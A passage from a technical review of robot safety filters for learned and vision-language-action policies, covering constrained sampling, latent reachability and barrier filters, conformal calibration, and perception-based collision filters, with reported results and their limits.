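Bhattacharya and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves and report each at the best settings they tried. Their own result for CS-Pi was somewhat lucky. Four further evaluations with the same $k$ averaged 75.8%, with a low of 70.7%. That is still about 20 points above projection. CS-Pi also scored 74.0% without the final projection.

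CS-Pi's actions stayed close to the unmodified policy, with a median log-likelihood of 9.68 against the policy's 10.00, while projection drifted somewhat further away, at 8.45. The means were 17.96 for CS-Pi, 15.02 for the unmodified policy and 11.41 for projection, but a few chunks dominate them, so they are weak evidence that CS-Pi's actions are more typical of the policy than the policy's own.

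The shelf test also doesn't show that CS-Pi switches routes on a robot arm. With $k = 50$, the average $n$ in the first round was 0.994, so the mixture contained less than 1% noise and each new draw stayed close to the projected chunk. The gain probably came from the policy smoothing out the projection and bringing the arm back towards the cube. When Bhattacharya and colleagues set $k = 1$, which adds much more noise, the loop stopped making progress and safe success fell to 66.7%.

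The number of network calls also understates the computing time, because it leaves out the search for the nearest safe chunk. A whole run took 164 seconds of computing with SafeDiffuser, 76 with CS-Pi, 49 with projection and under 5 with the unmodified policy.

### An easier task and a real arm

In a simpler task, where a point had to cross a plane with obstacles, SafeDiffuser did as well as CS-Pi. Over six scenes with 200 runs each, the safe success rate was 100% for SafeDiffuser, 99.8% for projection, 99.0% for CS-Pi and 45.2% for SafeFlowMatcher. SafeDiffuser used 92 network calls per run, and CS-Pi used 283.

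Projection succeeded in nearly every run here even though its mean log-likelihood fell from 1.66 to −85.89. A point that only has to reach a goal can still succeed with strange motions, but an arm that has to grasp a cube cannot. Low likelihood therefore indicates a risk of failure but does not measure failure itself.

Guidance had an average success rate of 67.2% in the two-dimensional scenes, with large differences between scenes. It succeeded in nearly every run where one safe corridor dominated, but in only 15% and 7% of runs in two scenes where the safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used.

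Bhattacharya and colleagues also ran 20 trials of each method on the apple task described earlier, with π0.5 on a real arm.

| Method | Safe success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 10% | 0.069 s |
| Trust Sampling | 20% | 0.135 s |
| Gradient guidance | 25% | 0.139 s |
| Projection | 40% | 0.099 s |
| CS-Pi | 55% | 0.143 s |

CS-Pi clearly improved on the unmodified policy, but 20 trials are too few to rank it against projection. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as 11 successes to eight would arise by chance about half the time, and a gap as large as the one between CS-Pi and guidance would arise about one time in ten.

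Research groups also got different results on whether guidance or projection works better. Projection beat guidance on the shelf and, less clearly, on the real arm, but Guo and Kavraki found that guidance did much better. The tasks, solvers and forms of guidance all differed, and each group set up the competing methods itself. Until someone tests CS-Pi against Guo and Kavraki's guidance on the same task, there is no good basis for choosing between them.

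### Collisions after the final projection

Bhattacharya and colleagues do not prove that repeated rounds eventually lead to a safe chunk. In the hardest scene of the plane task, the average distance to the safe set fell from 4.1 to 2.9 and then stopped falling. The final projection is meant for such cases and guarantees a safe chunk if one exists and the projection is exact.

On the real arm, the first draw was safe for 73.9% of chunks, and the loop found a safe draw for another 21.2%. The remaining 4.8% went to the final projection, which was not exact. The projected motion still overlapped an obstacle by a median of 9.7 mm, and by more than 40 mm in the worst 5% of cases. The free space around obstacles is not convex, so a solver searching for the nearest safe chunk may return only an approximate answer. These approximate projections probably explain some of the five collisions in the 150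 shelf runs.

A second cause on the real arm was that the controller left the gripper about 50 mm short of each commanded waypoint, so the arm could touch something even when the planned chunk was collision-free. This affected all the methods equally.

A last safety check on the projected chunk, with a stored failsafe trajectory for when it fails, would take care of the first problem.

Even exact sampling can accept a chunk that is safe in itself but ends too close to the wall for the robot to stop before hitting it. The designer can exclude such chunks by adding to $C$ the condition that the robot can stop safely from where the chunk ends. Fewer draws then pass, so the expected number of draws, $1/Z$, goes up.

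## Learned filters for constraints that cannot be written as a formula

Most of the filters described so far need a formula or a geometric model for their constraint, such as the distance to a shelf or the region a person could reach. For many everyday constraints, nobody can write one down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, and the bag changes shape as the gripper pulls on it. There is no obvious way to measure how far the bag is from spilling, but anyone can tell from an image whether there are sweets on the table.

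By then it is too late to act. If the arm yanks the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though the images still show a full bag. Similarly, the robot 0.2 m from the wall had not yet hit it but could no longer avoid doing so.

### The value of the best possible escape

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for working out which states a system can still escape from. It starts with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, and looks for a value function $V$ that satisfies

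$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The maximum selects the action that leads to the next state with the highest $V$, and the minimum takes the smaller of that value and the present margin $\ell(s)$. $V(s)$ is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it chooses its actions to keep that smallest margin as large as possible. If $V(s)$ is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure. This is called a fixed-point equation because $V$ appears on both sides. A computer can solve it by starting with $V = \ell$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

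For the robot driving at the wall, $\ell$ is the distance $d$, and $V$ is the stopping margin, $d - v^2/2b$. At 0.2 m and 1 m/s, $\ell$ is 0.2 but $V$ is −0.05. In general, the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest control-invariant safe set, and $V$ can serve as a barrier function on it.

The exact method stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid holds a million values in three dimensions and $10^{14}$ in seven. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so a grid over images is impractical.

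### Learning the parts from images

A latent safety filter replaces each part of the equation with a learned one. A world model compresses the camera images and the arm's pose into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts how an action changes it. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin $\ell(z)$. Reinforcement learning then finds an approximate value function, along with a safety policy that tries to maximise it, by practising inside the world model's predictions instead of on the robot. It solves a slightly different equation,

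$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} \mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, ensures that there is a single solution for the learning to converge to.

Discounting also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the classifier outputs only 1 or −1. A state from which failure is certain in $k$ steps then has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, this is positive from 35 steps onwards, so at 15 steps a second the filter would miss an unavoidable failure more than about 2.3 seconds away. That hardly matters for sweets, which fall out quickly, but it could matter for a slow leak.

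At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state for the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step.

Nakamura and colleagues checked the approximation against an exact answer using a simulated car with three state variables. The filter received only images and the car's heading. Of the states from which the car could not avoid failure, it classified 1.4% as safe. For the bag, they recorded 1,300 motions (1,000 with random actions, 150 safe pickups and 150 spills) and labelled the images by hand.

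They then tested the filter on a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only a single sweet fell out. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in 30.

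The same filter worked with Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had never learned how the new bags move. The filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict, so the training data has to include failures.

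### Why switching stalls the task

The safety policy that this filter switches to does not account for the task, so it can prevent a spill by leaving the bag on the table. Once the danger has passed, the diffusion policy is likely to propose the same lift again, and the filter will block it again.

The alternative is to look for a safe action close to the proposed one, as barrier filters do. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, built such a filter for latent states and called it LatentCBF. It uses a network $Q(z,a)$, the critic, which estimates the safety value after action $a$. If $\pi_s(z)$ is the safety policy's action, the filter allows every action with

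$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \kappa\,\big(Q(z,\pi_s(z)) - \epsilon\big)$$

This is the CBF condition for discrete time steps, with the learned value in place of $h$. The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the available safety margin that an action must preserve, and $\epsilon$ allows for learning errors. If the safest action scores 0.45, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.85$, any action that scores at least 0.39 passes.

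The condition is no longer linear in the action, so a quadratic program can't enforce it. LatentCBF instead samples thousands of candidate actions from the task policy and the safety policy, discards those that fail the condition, and executes the remaining one closest to the task policy's proposal. Scoring 7,600 candidates took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting each outcome with the world model first would have been too slow, since it took 115 milliseconds for just 30 candidates.

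### A value function with a useful slope

This search works only if safer actions get higher scores, and with an ordinary classifier they don't. Training pushes the classifier's output to one fixed value for safe images and another for failures, with a jump in between. The value function has the same jump. If $\ell$ is 1 in front of the wall and −1 beyond it, then $V$ is 1 wherever the robot can still stop and −1 everywhere else. Driving on at full speed scores 1 at ten metres and still scores 1 just before the last point where braking works. A slightly risky action gets the same score as a harmless one, so the filter intervenes abruptly, at the last moment.

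Nakamura and colleagues relate the two slopes in a theorem. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the constants of the margin and the value function, and let $L_f$ be the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the distance between two states. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \ \le\ L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

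The value function can be steeper than the margin by at most a fixed factor. This follows from the discounted equation, which gives $L_V \le (1-\gamma)L_\ell + \gamma\max\{L_\ell, L_f L_V\}$. If $L_\ell$ is the larger term in the maximum, the right-hand side equals $L_\ell$. If $L_f L_V$ is larger, solving for $L_V$ gives the fraction.

The theorem gives the method only limited support. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $L_f = 1.01$, the value function can be about twice as steep as the margin, and at $L_f = 1.03$ the theorem's condition fails. A bag that is about to tip probably magnifies small differences faster than that. The theorem shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value function, but not that it is necessary. It also sets only an upper limit on steepness, which a perfectly flat function would satisfy while being useless to the filter.

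The remedy takes care of flatness too. While training the margin function, Nakamura and colleagues add a gradient penalty,

$$\big(\|\nabla \ell(\hat z)\| - \beta\big)^2$$

at random points $\hat z$ on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The penalty discourages slopes above and below $\beta$, so the margin tends to fall steadily from safe states to failures. A further term keeps its zero level at the boundary of the failure set. None of this requires new labels. In a simulated car task, the largest jump in the margin within one time step fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the classifier remained as accurate as before.

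Their other remedy changes the critic's training data. Reinforcement learning normally trains the critic on the safety policy's own actions, but a safety policy may never grasp the bag. The critic's scores for lifting motions, which the filter has to evaluate, are then little better than guesses. LatentCBF therefore uses a task policy for half of the practice runs. When Nakamura and colleagues left out these runs and replayed an unsafe lift, the filter let through erratic motions and the robot spilled in 20% of trials.

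This remedy makes the filter less independent of the policy. LatentCBF's critic is most reliable for motions like those of the task policy it was trained with, so a supplier who updates the policy may also have to retrain the critic.

### Sixty trials with a bag of sweets

In the main experiment, a real robot arm using a diffusion policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations had to lift the open bag. Nakamura and colleagues chose three starting positions, one where the policy always acted unsafely, one where it always acted safely, and one where its behaviour varied. They ran each method 20 times from each position. A stall is a trial in which nothing spilled but the robot never lifted the bag.

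| Filter | Success, unsafe start | Success, safe start | Success, mixed start | All: spilled | All: stalled | All: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without gradient penalty | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but left successes at 23 of 60. LatentCBF raised them to 48. Without the gradient penalty, the same search for a nearby safe action did no better than switching, which is strong evidence that the slope matters in practice, regardless of the theorem's limits.

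All the methods did equally well from the safe starting position, so the overall figures depend on which starting positions were chosen. From the mixed position, LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of trials, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to intervention-induced shift.

### What the learned parts take away

LatentCBF has no formal guarantee of preventing spills. Nakamura and colleagues state that its reliance on learned representations, learned dynamics and approximate values rules out such guarantees. The monitor and the fallback are both learned, and either can be wrong.

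The encoder can make a safety filter fail even if everything after it is perfect. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system whose latent model makes no errors and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The encoder has discarded the information that matters, so no monitor that works from its output can detect the problem. The paper also proves that if the discarded part of the motion dies out by itself, a barrier function on the latent state certifies the real system, as long as it keeps two extra margins, one for model error and one for differences in safety that the encoder can't represent.

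*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* found this kind of loss in an ordinary world model. A ball had to roll through a simulated maze with a block in it. The experimenters made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the camera images, but the filter classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs.

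### What conformal calibration restores

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the past errors of any predictor to bound its future errors. In the maze study, the filter gives each action a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The experimenters set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 hazardous actions that the network hadn't trained on. A new hazardous action is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the filter wrongly accepts it is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

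This argument requires the old and new actions to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from the same source. However, the calibration hazards came from random pushes, which differ from the actions of a planner or a trained policy. The bound also covers a single hazardous action rather than a whole task. If a policy proposed 20 hazardous actions in a row and the errors were independent, a 2% miss rate would let at least one through in about a third of cases.

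A filter can also have a low overall miss rate but miss many hazards of one type. The filter that used the world model's own latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block, and it refused 30% of the safe actions. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, accepted 2.1% of all hazards and 2.9% of the block hazards, and refused 16% of the safe actions. Conformal calibration sets the overall miss rate regardless of the filter's quality, but a worse filter refuses more safe actions to reach that rate.

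### A bound on the average over time

Successive moments of one robot run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore uses a version of conformal inference that adjusts during the run. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, estimates the safety value as $Q$ before each action, then recomputes the estimate from the next image. The score is the amount by which the first estimate was too optimistic. The filter calculates an allowance $q_t$ from past scores, and the robot may follow the task policy only if the policy's estimated value exceeds the usual threshold by at least $q_t$.

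An error, $e_t = 1$, means that the estimate was too optimistic by more than $q_t$. The designer picks a target error rate $m$ and a step size $\lambda$, and after each step the filter updates

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \lambda\,(m - e_t)$$

and sets $q_{t+1}$ so that a share $m_{t+1}$ of the past scores lies above it. With $m = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each error lowers $m_t$ by 0.04, which increases the allowance, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. If $m_t$ drops to about zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over. Since $m_t$ can't drift far in either direction, there must be about four good steps for every error. For a run of $T$ steps that starts with $m_1 = m$,

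$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - m\right| \ \le\ \frac{\max\{m,\,1-m\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

With these settings, errors make up at most 21.7% of 1,000 steps and at most 37% of 100 steps. The bound holds for any sequence of events, with no assumption about probabilities.

The theorem only limits how often the learned value turns out lower than the filter had allowed for, not how often the robot fails. The errors may all come at the worst moments, and the method doesn't certify the safety policy. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. They also apply the 20% limit to just the steps that the task policy controls, which doesn't follow from the theorem. If the task policy controls only half the steps, all the errors could fall in that half and make up 40% of it.

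In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the learned value was negative on 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive one. These counts are again based on the learned value, not actual collisions. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter and about 1.2 with either filter.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how the method can fail. They let a simulated car drive onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The adaptive filter's score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. Both estimates came from a critic trained in the same outdated world model, so they agreed even though both were wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble of predictors also stayed low. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses that disagreement as its warning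 signal.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one computed from the next image. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that distance of its prediction. In 480 runs on a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, this worked much better than competing filters when the images were out of date, and the best of those filters rescued only half as many failing runs. The accompanying theorem is weak. With the settings for the real arm, it implies only that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error stays within the filter's allowance on at least 55% of steps, minus a term that shrinks as runs get longer. It also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a filter can break this condition by changing the robot's behaviour. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

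### A bound on whole runs

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) bounds the probability of an actual failure. In its simulation, a car meets a person crossing the road, who may be on foot or on a Segway. The car's filter works in belief space, meaning its input includes both the physical positions and the probability the car assigns to each possibility. Once the car is fairly sure the person is on foot, the filter no longer has to allow for the speed of a Segway.

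To verify this learned filter, Hu draws $N$ random starting states from the set the filter considers safe, simulates each for ten seconds, and counts the $k$ runs that end in a collision or off the road. If

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{N-i} \ \le\ \beta$$

then, with confidence $1-\beta$, the probability that a new run fails is at most $p$. The sum is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate were $p$, so the test rules out rates that would make the observed result very unlikely.

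With 20,000 runs, 438 failures and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, Hu certified a safety rate of 97.34%. In 338 of the failures, the car had misjudged what the person might do. Hu therefore trained a second classifier to predict when this would happen and repeated the test using only starting states that the classifier accepted. This test produced 107 failures, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. However, the car must hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter in the roughly 5% of situations that the classifier rejects.

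The probability applies to starting states drawn independently from the same distribution as in the test. It holds only if the person follows the same policy, which Hu trained to be as troublesome as possible, the filter does not change how the interaction unfolds, and the simulator matches reality. Even then, a failure rate of 0.79% allows about eight failures in 1,000 encounters.

This approach takes a lot of work for the bag of sweets, because no good simulator exists and every run needs a real robot. If LatentCBF's 60 spill-free trials were random draws from the situations the robot will face, they would support a spill rate of at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 trials without a spill. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which includes a test with a real rope, tries to get more out of limited data by proving a probabilistic guarantee for reachable sets inside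 a latent world model, but a learned classifier still defines its constraint.

### Constraints given in words

A latent filter enforces only the constraint it was trained on, so one trained to prevent spilled sweets won't protect a vase. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user set the constraint at run time by supplying an image of what the robot should avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a sentence instead, such as "avoid the milk box". They found that adding this sentence to a VLA's instructions is not a reliable alternative, because it can have little effect on the model's actions.

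One learned critic and one learned safety policy cover all the constraints. Their input comes from the vision-language part of π0.5, which jointly processes the images, the arm's pose and a sentence naming the objects to avoid. In simulation, an arm had to put a block in a goal area or wipe a surface without touching those objects. One version of the filter worked from images, while another received the exact positions of all objects. The results are averages over 50 scenes.

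| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter, from images | Filter, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing | Success | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Placing | Collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Wiping | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Wiping | Collision | 84% | 72% | 48% |

The filter reduced collisions but prevented most of the wiping. In the placing task, runs with a collision can still count as successes. The rate of success without a collision is 24% with no filter and could be anywhere from 0 to 40% with the image-based filter, so it is unclear whether the filter helped overall.

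The results were better when the sentence told the robot which of three blocks to pick up next. The unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong block and never built the stack. With the image-based filter, it grasped the blocks in the right order in 80% of runs and finished the stack in 52%, but it never finished a stack of four blocks.

The filter does respond to the sentence. In another placing test, the controller steered the arm straight at an object. The arm touched the object in 26% of runs when the sentence named it as an obstacle and in 74% when it didn't. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the sentence had much less effect. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys the sentence.

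During training, the simulator supplied the exact distance to every object. Those distances aren't available in a real kitchen, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could detect a robot's constraint violations from images. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6%, but also flagged 64.4% of the harmless images as failures. Several others labelled almost every image as safe, which is more dangerous in a safety filter than raising false alarms.

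## What the guarantees assume about sensing, geometry and timing

Even a constraint that can be written as a formula usually depends on images. A barrier function for collisions needs the distance between the arm and an obstacle, and outside a simulator that distance generally comes from cameras. The proof assumes that software has correctly turned the pixels into shapes and positions. If the software makes a mistake, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the robot's actual surroundings.

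### Six links from camera to motor

Consider the claim that a robot arm will never hit a person's hand while it is moving. A proof of this claim relies on six assumptions:

| Link | What the proof assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software finds every hazard | It labels the hand as part of the object to be grasped |
| Shape | The modelled shape encloses the whole hazard | The cameras see only one side |
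| Robot | The model covers every moving part and anything the gripper holds | The elbow hits something |
| Motion | The hazard moves no faster than a stated bound | The person stumbles |
| Tracking | The arm follows its commands within a stated error | A low-level controller lags behind |
| Timing | The check finishes before the robot acts on the command | The solver overruns |

RAIL and PACS also depend on correct obstacle positions and accurate tracking. PACS additionally needs a bound on how fast people can move, while RAIL assumes obstacles are stationary.

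If the theorem is correct, a collision can happen only when at least one assumption fails. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{6} \Pr(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails})$$

If each of the six assumptions fails in 1% of runs, the robot collides in at most 6% of runs, even if the failures are related. To bound the collision rate with the theorem, one has to measure how often each assumption fails.

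### From a picture to an ellipsoid

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that derives a barrier function from images and places it behind an existing VLA. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at one image and names the object most likely to get in the arm's way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector that accepts free text draws a box around the best match.
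3. Two depth cameras measure the distance to the surfaces in that region, which gives a cloud of points in space.
4. The software removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and finally everything outside the largest cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points.
6. A barrier filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper.

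The last step needs a measure of the gap between two ellipsoids. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use a convenient form of it. Let $d$ be the vector from the centre of the obstacle's ellipsoid to the centre of the robot's. For a direction $n$ of length 1, let $r_1(n)$ and $r_2(n)$ be how far the two ellipsoids extend from their centres along $n$. The gap in that direction is

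$$h(n) = n \cdot d - r_1(n) - r_2(n)$$

If a matrix $Q$ describes the shape of an ellipsoid, the ellipsoid extends $r(n) = \sqrt{n^\top Q\,n}$ from its centre in the unit direction $n$. If two ellipsoids have centres 30 cm apart and extend 12 cm and 6 cm towards each other, the gap between them is 12 cm. A positive gap in even one direction leaves room for a plane between the ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. AEGIS uses a similar construction, and its quadratic program adjusts the plane and the robot's command together.

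Under the theorem by Hu and colleagues, the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the two ellipsoids enclose the real gripper and the real obstacle. The barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart, and therefore whatever is inside them. The theorem explicitly assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle, filtered the points precisely and represented the obstacle completely.

Step 4 can break the last of these assumptions. Suppose the obstacle is a can, 20 cm tall with a radius of 4 cm, and the measured points are spread evenly up its side. Removing the farthest fifth of the points cuts 2 cm off each end. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points has a radius of 3.4 cm at the height of the can's rim, so the rim sticks out by 6 mm all the way round. The gripper could touch the rim while $h$ was still positive.

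### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they made by adding everyday objects as obstacles to existing tasks. It has 32 scenes with 50 episodes each. An episode with a collision can still count as a success.

| Task suite | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, AEGIS | Success, no filter | Success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
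| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter raised the average success rate partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then blocked the target. The Long suite, whose tasks chain several steps, was the exception. Hu and colleagues also saw the filter push the arm to heights rare in the training data, and the policy then sometimes failed to recover.

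With AEGIS, the robot still collided in 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions, the removal of too many points, and parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. They also plot $h$ during an episode and take its positive values to confirm that the filter works. This is weak evidence, because $h$ measures the gap to the estimated ellipsoid, which may not match the real obstacle. On a real arm, they compare the filtered and unfiltered policies in a video but report no collision rates.

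Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured how much perception errors contribute to collisions. A filter similar to AEGIS, covering only the gripper, had a collision rate of 31.3%. The rate was 21.9% when the filter used exact obstacle geometry from the simulator, so perfect perception removed less than a third of the collisions. Covering the wrist and forearm as well reduced the rate to 14.4%.

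Several things could explain the remaining 14.4%. The elbow and upper arm were still unprotected, and the filter only approximated how the forearm would move. The benchmark also counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, even if another object pushed it. Finally, when Agarwal's quadratic program has no solution, the robot executes the policy's original action, so the filter stops protecting the robot in situations that are likely to be dangerous. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop instead, which is better when standing still is safe.

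Applying the constraint during sampling doesn't avoid these problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) adds barrier constraints to the flow-matching process, but the robot still collided in 17% of SafeLIBERO episodes.

Training on safe examples doesn't replace a filter. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) used a motion planner to produce 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and fine-tuned several VLAs on them. In the hardest tasks, where the arm had to avoid a hand holding an unfamiliar object, π0.5 completed 51.3% of trials and collided in 10.0%. The planner, which had access to the exact geometry, completed 87.0% and never collided. Increasing demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 lowered π0.5's collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. The study didn't test runtime filters.

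### Keeping up with a moving obstacle

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. Repeating the whole procedure at every step would take too long. On Agarwal's laptop hardware, naming the obstacle took 1.15 seconds and detecting it took 0.46 seconds.

Park and colleagues avoid the first of these delays by reading the policy's target from the policy's own network. They found that one of the attention heads in π0.5, the parts of a transformer that determine how strongly it weights each piece of its input, gives most weight to the image region showing the object the policy is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and all others as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, it treats them all as obstacles. A separate tracker updates the objects' positions.

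They compared this with a filter that received the exact obstacle position at the start but never updated it. The table shows averages over the four task suites.

| Filter | Static: collision | Static: safe success | Moving: collision | Moving: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Exact position, never updated | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Target from attention, positions updated | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

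An accurate but outdated position was almost useless once the obstacle moved. With updated positions, the filter worked about as well for moving obstacles as for stationary ones.

The drawback is that the filter now depends on the policy. If π0.5 mistakenly reaches for a glass next to the cup, its attention will probably be on the glass, and the filter will then stop protecting it. The proof for an ordinary safety filter holds for any policy, but here a policy error can remove an obstacle from the constraint. The method also requires access to the network's internals.

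A positive $h(n)$ shows that the two ellipsoids are apart, so Park and colleagues are too cautious when they call it a practical margin rather than a formal certificate. Their reason is that the formula leaves out the position of the separating plane. The guarantee is still limited, because the quadratic program uses a linear approximation of $h$ over each time step and the ellipsoids are only estimates.

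Agarwal still uses the vision-language model to name the obstacle but tracks the obstacle's movement with optical flow, which follows small patches of pixels from one image to the next. The filter shifts the ellipsoid every five steps, or 0.25 seconds, on the assumption that the obstacle stays at the same height and doesn't rotate much. Across six patterns of obstacle movement, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the safe success rate from 29.4% to 50.4%.

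For an obstacle that moved 30 cm away during the episode, Agarwal also separated the sources of error:

| Obstacle information | Collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position from the start, never updated | 30.3% |
| Detected shape, movement from optical flow | 22.4% |
| Detected shape, exact movement | 20.2% |
| Exact shape and movement | 18.4% |

The version without updates also used a different text prompt for the detector, so not all of its disadvantage comes from the outdated position. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter protected that one instead.

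These obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled about 1 cm in the 0.25 seconds between updates. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s would travel 40 cm in that time. The results therefore apply to slowly moving objects, not to people reaching into the workspace.

Agarwal also tested the filter on a small real arm while someone carried an obstacle across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 90, by Fisher's exact test.

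### Covering the whole arm and the object it holds

Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. *VLPSA* covers the entire arm and can represent obstacles of any shape. Its software divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth measurements to mark each cell as free or occupied. It then computes a barrier function by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

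$$\nabla^2 h = f, \quad f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

In one dimension, with walls at $0$ and $L$ and $f = -2$, the solution is $h = x(L-x)$, which is zero at both walls and positive between them. In three dimensions, the equation gives a smooth function that is positive in the free space and zero on the surface of every obstacle.

The filter can't impose a constraint at every point on the arm, so it uses a finite set of points, spaced so that every part of the arm's surface is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The software also enlarges every obstacle by $\varepsilon$. A point outside an enlarged obstacle is more than $\varepsilon$ from the real obstacle, so no part of the surface within $\varepsilon$ of that point can touch the obstacle. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points around it.

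*VLPSA* includes its own comparison on SafeLIBERO, in which AEGIS received the correct obstacle name from the simulator:

| Filter | Collision-free | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
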